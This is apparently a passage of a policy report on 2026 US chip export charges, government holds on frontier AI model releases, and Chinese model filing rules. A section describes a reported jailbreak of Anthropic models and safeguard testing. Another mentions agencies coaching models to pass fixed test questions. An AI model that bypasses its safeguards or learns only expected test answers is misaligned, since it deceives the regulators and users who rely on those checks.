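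The 25% charge took a different legal form. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described Teter's interview the day after it took place. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that Teter had warned there was no legal basis for paying the government directly, and that the administration then devised a 25% tariff.

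A tariff is a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. The government can use one to charge for exports of the H200 because the chips enter the United States first. A Taiwanese company makes them, and a Commerce Department rule of January 2026 requires an independent laboratory to test them in the United States before they go to China.

A court might decide that a tax on chips imported only to be re-exported is a tax on exports. But someone would have to sue, and Nvidia has the most obvious reason to. Huang told the committees that Nvidia would comply with a properly made rule that covered the whole industry, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). He described the 25% as a fee for inspecting the technology, but inspection probably costs far less than a quarter of a chip's price.

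The tariff cannot have raised much so far. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, so the government's 25% would be less than 0.25% of that revenue. The tariff would raise far more if trade were otherwise unrestricted. Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year, and 25% of that would be $25 billion.

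### The second permit, from Beijing

American officials have approved many more chips for China than Nvidia has delivered there. Chipmakers asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences, approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nearly 580,000 were H200s. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

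EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China and Hong Kong.

Part of the reason is that China also requires permission. Its officials at first blocked H200 imports. By August they had begun to allow some deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of the chips each company may buy must stay outside the mainland. For many that means Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia wrote off $400 million of surplus H200 stock and left Chinese data-centre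 sales out of its forecasts.

Industrial policy explains Beijing's behaviour much better than charging for permits does. The outcome resembles the model in which two officials each charge for a permit and together stop most of the trade, but there is no sign that Beijing was charging anything. It turned away nearly all customers, whereas an official who wants money has to let some through. James describes a country seeking independence in semiconductors, where domestic manufacturers had taken over the market by the time the H200 arrived.

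A Chinese import quota would also change the effect of Washington's charge. Suppose Beijing admits 10,000 chips a year, whatever their price, while Chinese companies want 200,000. If Washington dropped its 25% charge, Nvidia would earn more or its customers would pay less, but no more chips would enter China. In the model, by contrast, trade increases whenever either official charges less.

Washington treated export licences more as a source of revenue, but not only as that. It has kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips off the Chinese market, whereas an administration that cared only about revenue would start with the most valuable chips. It also approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to send, fewer than such an administration would have. That fraction is only weak evidence of careful screening, because some applications may still have been pending and companies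 may have asked for more than they expected to get. The ban on the newest chips is stronger evidence that security still mattered.

### Who wrote the security conditions?

Officials who want to extract money usually benefit from delay, but Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. The sources are anonymous, and the reports do not show that he wanted the revenue. He may simply have been carrying out the president's decision.

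Nvidia also lobbied for chip sales. Its lawyer, Teter, led a $10 million campaign and spoke several times a day to officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) lists three main conditions for an H200 licence under the January rule. The applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers. An independent laboratory must verify the chip's performance and security.

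Teter helped work out the terms for Chinese buyers. He testified that a senior Commerce official had asked him to do so, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). He sent a draft to prospective buyers, then included their edits in a proposal for Washington. Regulators often ask companies whether a condition is workable, and a chipmaker knows things about its products that officials do not. Letting the buyers edit terms meant to restrict them is harder to defend, especially since Teter knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on where the delivered H200s had ended up.

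This looks more like corrosive capture than extraction, because the danger is that the conditions were too weak. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also says that Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales, and that BIS approved chips for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. However, the Pentagon listed some of these buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

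### Safety condition or demand?

The questions that help distinguish a safety condition from a demand also apply to chip export licences. Judged by those questions, the 25% charge and the January conditions are not equally convincing as safety conditions.

| Condition | Reduces the security risk? | Known before investing? | Same for similar firms? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the price | Only by making chips dearer | No | If the tariff covers all comparable chips | The Treasury |
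| Independent testing in the US | Somewhat | Only from January 2026 | Yes | The public, and the Treasury if testing makes the tariff possible |
| Customer screening by the buyer | If someone checks it | Only from January 2026 | Yes | The public |
| No loss of capacity for US customers | No | Only from January 2026 | Yes | American chip buyers |

The charge does worst on the first two questions. Nvidia designed both chips before anyone proposed the charge, and an H200 in a Chinese data centre trains the same models no matter who received part of the price. A high enough price could keep some chips out of China, but Beijing's limits were already doing that.

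The arrangement does better on the third question than it might have. Nvidia and AMD faced the same 15% rate in 2025, so there is no sign that the president was using the charge to favour one of them. Huang's insistence on an industry-wide rule makes sense because a charge does Nvidia less harm if its competitors also pay it.

Trump has a reasonable defence on the last question. "I don't want it myself," he said of the first deal, in which the money was to go to the government. Neither Huang's nor Teter's reported testimony suggests that he meant to keep any of it. Trump also argued that the H20 was an old chip, which would make selling it less risky.

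Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us", which does not sound like a victim's complaint. Nvidia would clearly rather keep 75% of the revenue from a sale than lose the sale. But whether access was a gift depends on whether the H200 was safe to sell. If it was safe, Nvidia was paying for a permission it should have had anyway, and otherwise it was buying an exception to the export controls.

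A third possibility is that the risk is real but modest, and a charge might make the seller take account of it, as a pollution tax does. That would be a respectable policy, but the charge would have to depend on the danger. Suppose two Chinese companies each order $100 million worth of chips. One sale has an expected security cost of $2 million, and the other, to a company that works with the army, has an expected security cost of $300 million. A 25% charge takes $25 million from each sale. That is far too much for the first and far too little for the second, which the government should refuse. Nobody involved has described the 25% as an estimate of harm, and it is unlikely to be one because it was bargained down from 50%.

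A donation is much harder to defend than a payment to the Treasury. According to Meeks, Huang told the committees that the White House had solicited $25 million from Nvidia for Trump's new ballroom (Davis, 2026, *Huang Told Congress Trump Sought a Cut of Nvidia’s China Chip Sales*). Nvidia received permission to sell the H200 months after the donation. The timing does not prove that the donation led to the permission, and Nvidia had many other reasons to want the president's goodwill. Still, a company waiting for a licence cannot easily refuse a request for money from the office that controls it, even if nobody mentions chips.

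The government may also seek a stake in Nvidia. Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about it, and White House officials reportedly took the idea seriously, though he had not yet raised it with the company. With a stake, the government would profit from Nvidia's sales worldwide while deciding which of them were too dangerous to allow.

### Can a restriction with a price still protect security?

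Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said of the 15% deal, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." Meeks said after Huang's interview that the administration had put national security "up for sale".

The bargain casts doubt on whether the officials who made it thought the H200 was a serious threat. It doesn't show that the restriction was never about security, because what a president charges for chips that can train AI models for the Chinese military doesn't affect whether they are dangerous.

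The charge also gives the government a reason to approve each new sale. Refusing a $1 billion order now costs the Treasury $250 million. That is small next to the federal budget, but an official who wants to refuse has to explain the lost revenue as well as the risk.

Companies and foreign governments may also begin to treat a ban as the first offer in a negotiation. In August 2025 Trump said he would consider letting Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance. When lawmakers asked Huang about a 25% fee on Blackwell sales, he said Nvidia would "of course comply". If the United States asks an ally to give up its own sales to China, the ally could fairly ask why it should not allow them and charge a fee instead.

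The administration has tightened export controls since mid-November 2026, including for data centres in other countries that rent computing power to Chinese companies. But many in Congress no longer want to leave decisions about chip exports to the president. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, as reported in Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The bill would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries and would ban Blackwell sales to China for two years. The ban would leave the president with no Blackwell permits to sell, but it would also prevent him from approving a harmless sale or offering one in exchange for a security concession from Beijing.

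## What happened when the US government began clearing frontier models one by one?

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. Even so, in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market using its export powers, which it also uses to control chips. The government also persuaded OpenAI to delay a model that month simply by asking.

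The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a different matter, and that dispute made critics more suspicious of what followed.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically because it could not see how the military used its models. At first the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

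In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

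These threats are hard to reconcile. A supplier can be both essential and untrustworthy, but a department that feared sabotage would be unlikely to force that supplier to provide more software. The threats make more sense as two ways to pressure Anthropic.

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

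Hegseth's announcement went far beyond choosing another supplier. Suppose a contractor has 1,000 employees working on a secret weapons system and 9,000 making civilian aircraft. The law he relied on let him keep Claude out of the weapons system, but his announcement would have taken it away from all 10,000 employees. Among civilian agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission cut off access within days, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

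### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, because the Pentagon had used two different supply chain laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The court also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk and that an injunction was appropriate.

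The order of events counted heavily against the government. Its whole justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. On 4 March the memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspicions of sabotage. By April officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos.

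Michael had one reasonable complaint. He said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits, which no commander would want to do during a battle. His other main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it.

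The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon under the other supply chain law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court had refused in April to suspend the designation, despite Anthropic's evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than judicial interference in how the military buys AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

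The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its own work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

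The Pentagon dispute resembles extraction more than any other episode here, although it did not concern permission to release a model. Officials wanted something valuable and threatened a much larger loss than the end of a contract. But they wanted freedom to use a product they were paying for, which a customer can reasonably insist on. As the California court noted, the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

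### An order withdrawn three hours before the signing

Meanwhile, the White House had drafted an executive order on examining powerful models before release. On 20 May it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next day. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

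Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. An unnamed official said that David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, had called the president that morning and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Another source said Trump "just hates regulation". These explanations are compatible, but only Trump gave his on the record.

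He signed a revised order on 2 June. It gave the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, down from 90 in the draft. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The industry got 60 of the 76 days those officials wanted cut.

That could be corrosive capture, but there was also a practical reason for a shorter period. Developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, 90-day reviews would leave the government with about six models to examine at any one time, and 30-day reviews with about two. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that the Commerce Department's testing centre has enough resources for the longer queue. But a 30-day review would miss a danger that takes 40 days to find.

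### What the voluntary order left open

Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's tests measure cyber capabilities, and both the tests and the threshold are classified. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate". A developer can ask whether its model is covered and offer the government early access.

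The 30-day limit applies only until the developer gives the model to trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so a model could spend 30 days with the government and another 60 with the partners without exceeding any limit in the order.

The government also helps choose the partners. It makes sense to give a hospital or a power company a head start, because it can fix weaknesses in its software before attackers get the same model. But the head start is also worth money. If only one of two competing security firms has early access, it can offer customers protection that the other cannot. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, acknowledge that this gives officials a way to pick winners and losers.

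The White House stated in the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Another clause expressly preserves the powers the government has under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a developer that thinks officials have treated it unfairly would need to sue under some other law.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

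Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The directive also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

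Most known details come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so they are one side's account. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) adds that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the directive. The letter cited national security without giving specifics. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

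A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, is far more dangerous than a narrow one, which works only for particular requests. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, none of whom had found a universal jailbreak.

The jailbreak the government described, only verbally, essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found the flaws minor and already known. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as capable at this kind of work.

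If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable did little to make anyone safer. But the government may have known more than it told the company, and a narrow jailbreak can lead to a broader one. The government also had reason to act fast, because Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. And it had reason to keep details out of a letter that could leak.

Even so, an export control was a strange response to this danger. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can, yet the directive itself would have let the Americans keep access while taking it away from a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. It also cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their critical systems. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, called the move "baffling" because the same administration had loosened chip controls for China, according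 to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

A week earlier, Trump had issued a memorandum on AI and national security that required agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system American forces depended on. The Commerce Department had now made Anthropic effectively disable a system that America's allies depended on.

The Wall Street Journal, cited by Just Security, reported that the letter followed a warning to the White House from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Amazon researchers had reportedly found the jailbreak. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, but it also develops competing models, so a shutdown would hurt one part of its business and might help another. Jassy may only have passed on a danger his staff had found, and the reports do not show that he asked for a shutdown. But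 a regulator that acts on a competitor's warning should check it with particular care, especially when the regulator does not publish the evidence.

Some people blamed Anthropic. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, thought Amodei's warnings had brought this on: "One reaps what one sows." Amodei had called for mandatory testing two days before the letter. But Anthropic wants the government to block models only through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, and the letter it received on a Friday evening did not follow such a process.

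The government allowed partial access again on 26 June and withdrew the directive, with conditions, on 30 June. In the earlier example, a model worth $3.5 billion loses 10% of its remaining value each month. An 18-day shutdown would cost its developer about 6% of that value, or $215 million, not counting customers who switch to a competitor and never return.

### GPT-5.6 waits for a green light

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and Altman began his announcement with "Bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reproduces these statements.

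The request was not legally binding, but OpenAI had good reason to agree. In the same example, a full 12-day delay would cost a developer about $145 million, and a limited preview would cost less because some customers could already use the model. Refusing might have led to an export directive like the one that had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could have seen that risk without an official mentioning it.

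OpenAI may also have agreed because it thought a short preview was sensible. A new model that is good at hacking can do less harm if defenders get it first. The statements do not describe any particular danger in GPT-5.6, or what officials learned in the 12 days to make a broad launch acceptable.

In early July the administration was negotiating with developers over voluntary standards for later releases, including benchmarks and timelines. *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), a The News International article relaying a Financial Times report, says the talks also covered who could have access to advanced models. Officials therefore had a say in who could use a model as well as when its developer could release it.

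### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the 1 August deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

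On 4 August officials met leading technology companies at the White House. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the next day, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that officials planned to exempt lower-cost open models from the review. Yet officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, describes a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right asking the White House to publish the framework.

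The US government had not begun clearing frontier models one by one by 13 October. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Secret rules help the companies that have read them, even if officials apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose two developers finish equally safe models on the same day, and the framework requires a test that takes 60 days. The first has read the framework and ran the test during training, so the government clears its model after a 30-day review. The second learns about the test only at the end of its 30-day review. It spends 60 days on the test and another 30 in a second review, and releases its model on day 120. If both models are worth as much and age as quickly as the one in the earlier example, the delay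 costs the first developer $350 million and the second $1.2 billion.

The companies that officials consult can also suggest changes before the rules are final. They will naturally recommend tests they already run, and no smaller company is there to object. Later, a company that has read the rules can tell when an official asks for something the rules don't require. Officials can therefore more easily delay or pressure a newcomer that hasn't read them.

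The planned exemption for lower-cost models should protect some newcomers, but a start-up working on an open model can't tell whether its model will qualify. Investors can't tell either, and may prefer to back a company that has seen the rules.

The government has a good reason to keep some of the framework secret. If it published the exact cyber tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses the NSA is looking for. The government may also have thought it practical to consult only the companies whose models were likely to be covered. But neither reason explains why it has kept the whole framework secret, since an attacker would learn very little from a timetable, a list of required documents or the rule for exempting open models.

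### Safety conditions or demands?

The questions used earlier to tell a safety condition from an improper demand give different answers for each episode.

| Condition | Reduces the stated risk? | Known before investing? | Same for similar firms? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the Pentagon "all lawful uses" | It removes two safety limits | No | Yes, but only Anthropic was blacklisted | The Pentagon |
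| Give the government up to 30 days' access | Yes, if testers find dangers and developers fix them | Only from June 2026, with a secret threshold | Yes on paper, for firms that take part | The public and the chosen partners |
| Cut off foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Disputed | No | Apparently not | The public if the danger was real, and competitors |
| Limit GPT-5.6 to a preview | Possibly | No | Unclear | The public if the danger was real, and the chosen partners |
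| Follow the unpublished framework | Outsiders cannot tell | Only by firms that have seen it | Not in practice | Firms that have seen it, and the public if the tests work |

The Pentagon's condition looks better on the third question than Anthropic's supporters might expect. Hegseth did not invent it for one company, since in January he had ordered officials to put the same clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The punishment, however, singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon could have ended the contract instead, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

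The Fable directive did badly on the third question if GPT-5.5 could do the same things as Fable and stayed on sale, as Anthropic said. The government may have had an innocent reason, such as concern about what else Fable could do once someone bypassed its safeguards. It could have answered the complaint by giving Anthropic a written comparison of the two models.

Trump's decision to withdraw the May order does not belong in the table, because he was not asking a developer for anything. It delayed a modest safety measure by 12 days and probably benefited developers who wanted less review.

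### Has anyone shown a payment or a favour?

No developer appears to have made a private payment or done an unrelated favour to get a model released. The California judgment, the developers' statements and the press reports do not describe such a deal. Neither does the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that accuses the administration of corruption and would have good reason to mention one. This is only limited reassurance, because a company that had done an official a favour in return for a quick release would have no reason to disclose it.

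The California court did find retaliation. It concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and that their actions had discouraged others from speaking. When a government punishes critics, other companies may show it loyalty without being asked. The legal dispute is not over, because the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's parallel designation, but that ruling involves a different law and does not by itself overturn the California findings.

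The motives behind the June decisions are much less clear. Anthropic called the Fable directive a "misunderstanding" when it arrived. In February, shortly after the blacklisting, Amodei told employees in a memo that the Pentagon disfavoured the company for not supporting Trump, among other reasons. He was not a neutral observer, and the memo is not evidence about a letter that a different department sent in June.

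The Center for American Progress describes more alarming possibilities, but it does not claim that any of them has happened. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. They could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. They could also secretly demand changes to what a model says. The first two would be easier to hide under the present arrangements than under a published licensing law, because outsiders do not know who the trusted partners are or why officials chose them.

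### Emergency, improvisation or licensing?

The cyber risk is the best argument for what the government did. After seeing what Mythos could do, officials had to decide whether millions of people should have a similar model before Congress could pass a law. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. The cyber risk is a weaker argument for how the government acted, since an emergency does not explain why a directive about a jailbreak applied only to foreigners, or why the framework was still secret months later.

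Just Security calls the episode improvisation, which seems right about how the government reached its decisions. The White House cancelled one order after a phone call, signed a milder one 12 days later and recalled a commercial model 10 days after that. The recall came 17 days after Frazier and Rozenshtein warned, on 26 May, that without a settled process, a White House under pressure would respond to a cyber threat with whatever it could put together quickly.

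The Center for American Progress thinks the individual steps add up to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, and says experts across the political spectrum agree. Strictly speaking, OpenAI did not need a licence, but the government could veto a model, as it had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Anthropic released them. After that, a request was enough to hold back GPT-5.6.

Frontier developers now face something close to a licensing system, but without the standard, deadline and way to appeal that a licensing law would normally set out. A veto should be harder to abuse than a licence because the official usually has to give a reason, but the Commerce Department gave hardly any on 12 June, and OpenAI then waited for approval much as a licence applicant would.

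## How do the approval systems of China and the European Union compare?

American officials had no licensing law when they held back AI models in 2026, so it is unclear from their conduct whether the problems came from licensing itself or from the lack of written rules. China and the European Union both have written rules. China reviews most public chatbots before launch, while the EU lets developers release models without permission and can act against them afterwards.

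### How a Chinese chatbot gets approved

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. A developer therefore faces the review after it has paid for training, when it is most exposed to holdup.

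Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice this includes all typical chatbots and image generators open to the public, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

The company first files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which is largely a formality. A service offered to the public then needs a second, much harder filing, which starts at the CAC's provincial office. The company submits a report on its own safety tests, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts to test the model before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the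 company adjusts the model and they test it again.

China's national authorities make the final decision. For example, Beijing's city government recommended a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant for filing, and several national bodies then reviewed it, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). An app that merely calls a model already on the list needs only a local registration.

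### What the test covers

The written standard is unusually detailed. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks. A company should write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them and update the questions every month. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of every listed risk. The company also needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a separate set of 500 harmless questions to check that the model does not refuse too often.

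Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable medical information. None of the 31 is explicitly about biological weapons or loss of control, so China's experience provides little evidence of how well licensing would prevent the catastrophes that worry Western supporters of AI licensing.

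China includes political demands in a published standard, whereas an American official who wanted a model to flatter the president would have to ask quietly. The Chinese demands apply to every company, and developers know about them before training. Those are two of the signs that help distinguish a safety condition from an improper demand, but these demands mainly benefit the ruling party. Written rules can make it harder for an official to single out one company, but they don't stop a government from writing its own political interests into them.

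The standard also leaves officials plenty of discretion. Suppose 96% of a model's answers pass the company's own test, but officials dislike three of the 20 answers they get from their test account. Bit Wise found no official information on what these government tests contain, so the company could not know whether three bad answers were too many. The CAC may have become more predictable since those interviews, which predate the current standard.

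### A filing that works like a licence

Scholars disagree about whether China's filing system is a form of licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say many companies now merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thinks the filing works more like a licence, because officials withhold their acceptance until they are satisfied. Sheehan's view fits the repeated testing better, since officials can keep a service offline until they approve of its answers.

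The measures set no deadline for the harder filing. They refer to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give officials 30 working days to accept a complete filing or explain what is missing. The harder filing usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, and a company that has to start again may wait a year. Beijing officials report an average of two months and describe one-on-one guidance for applicants in *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

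China has approved many generative AI services. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, with another 955 apps and functions registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total grew by about 50 filings a month, so China is not rationing approvals to protect a handful of established companies.

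Nobody outside the government knows how many applicants gave up, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, since a company can always change its model and try again. But an official who never formally refuses an application never has to justify a refusal. Chinese companies can in principle sue a government agency, but a company still going through rounds of testing has no decision to challenge.

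### Paid helpers, local subsidies and Apple's long wait

Some sellers offer help with the filing for a fee. A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student start-up and asked for help on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where sellers quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). One offered to write the documents in 15 working days and refund the fee if the CAC rejected them.

Like the agents who arranged driving licences in Delhi, these sellers hinted at special knowledge of how officials work. But the one offering a refund told the customer to improve the model, which suggests that it was selling paperwork rather than a false pass. Other agencies coach companies for the 2,000-question test, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Coaching is legitimate if it makes the model meet the standard generally,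 but it is less useful to the public if the model learns only the expected questions.

The fees are small compared with the cost of waiting. Suppose a start-up's product is worth $1 million and loses 10% of its remaining value each month. It would be worth $810,000 after a two-month review and about $590,000 after five months. The start-up would therefore be willing to pay up to $220,000 to an official who could shorten the review from five months to two, which is 20 times the highest price the sellers quoted.

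Besides giving access to the market, a successful filing can qualify an AI company for subsidies. Many Chinese cities now require one before they give a company research money or cheap computing power, and some of these subsidies run to millions of yuan. This raises the amount an applicant might pay for approval. It also gives cities a reason to help local companies pass, especially since many subsidies are only for companies incorporated in the city.

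Beijing had 30% of China's filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). The city's guidance for applicants may have helped, but Beijing also has many AI companies. If companies could choose any city and that city's decision were final, competition between cities might reduce bribes but also weaken the test. China's national review limits both effects.

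Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and other large companies helped draft the standard, as did DeepSeek. So did NetEase and RealAI, which sell safety services to developers. These companies have useful expertise, and eight universities and about ten public bodies also took part. But a company that sells compliance help gains from complicated rules, and ChinaTalk points out that a student start-up has to meet the same requirements as Alibaba.

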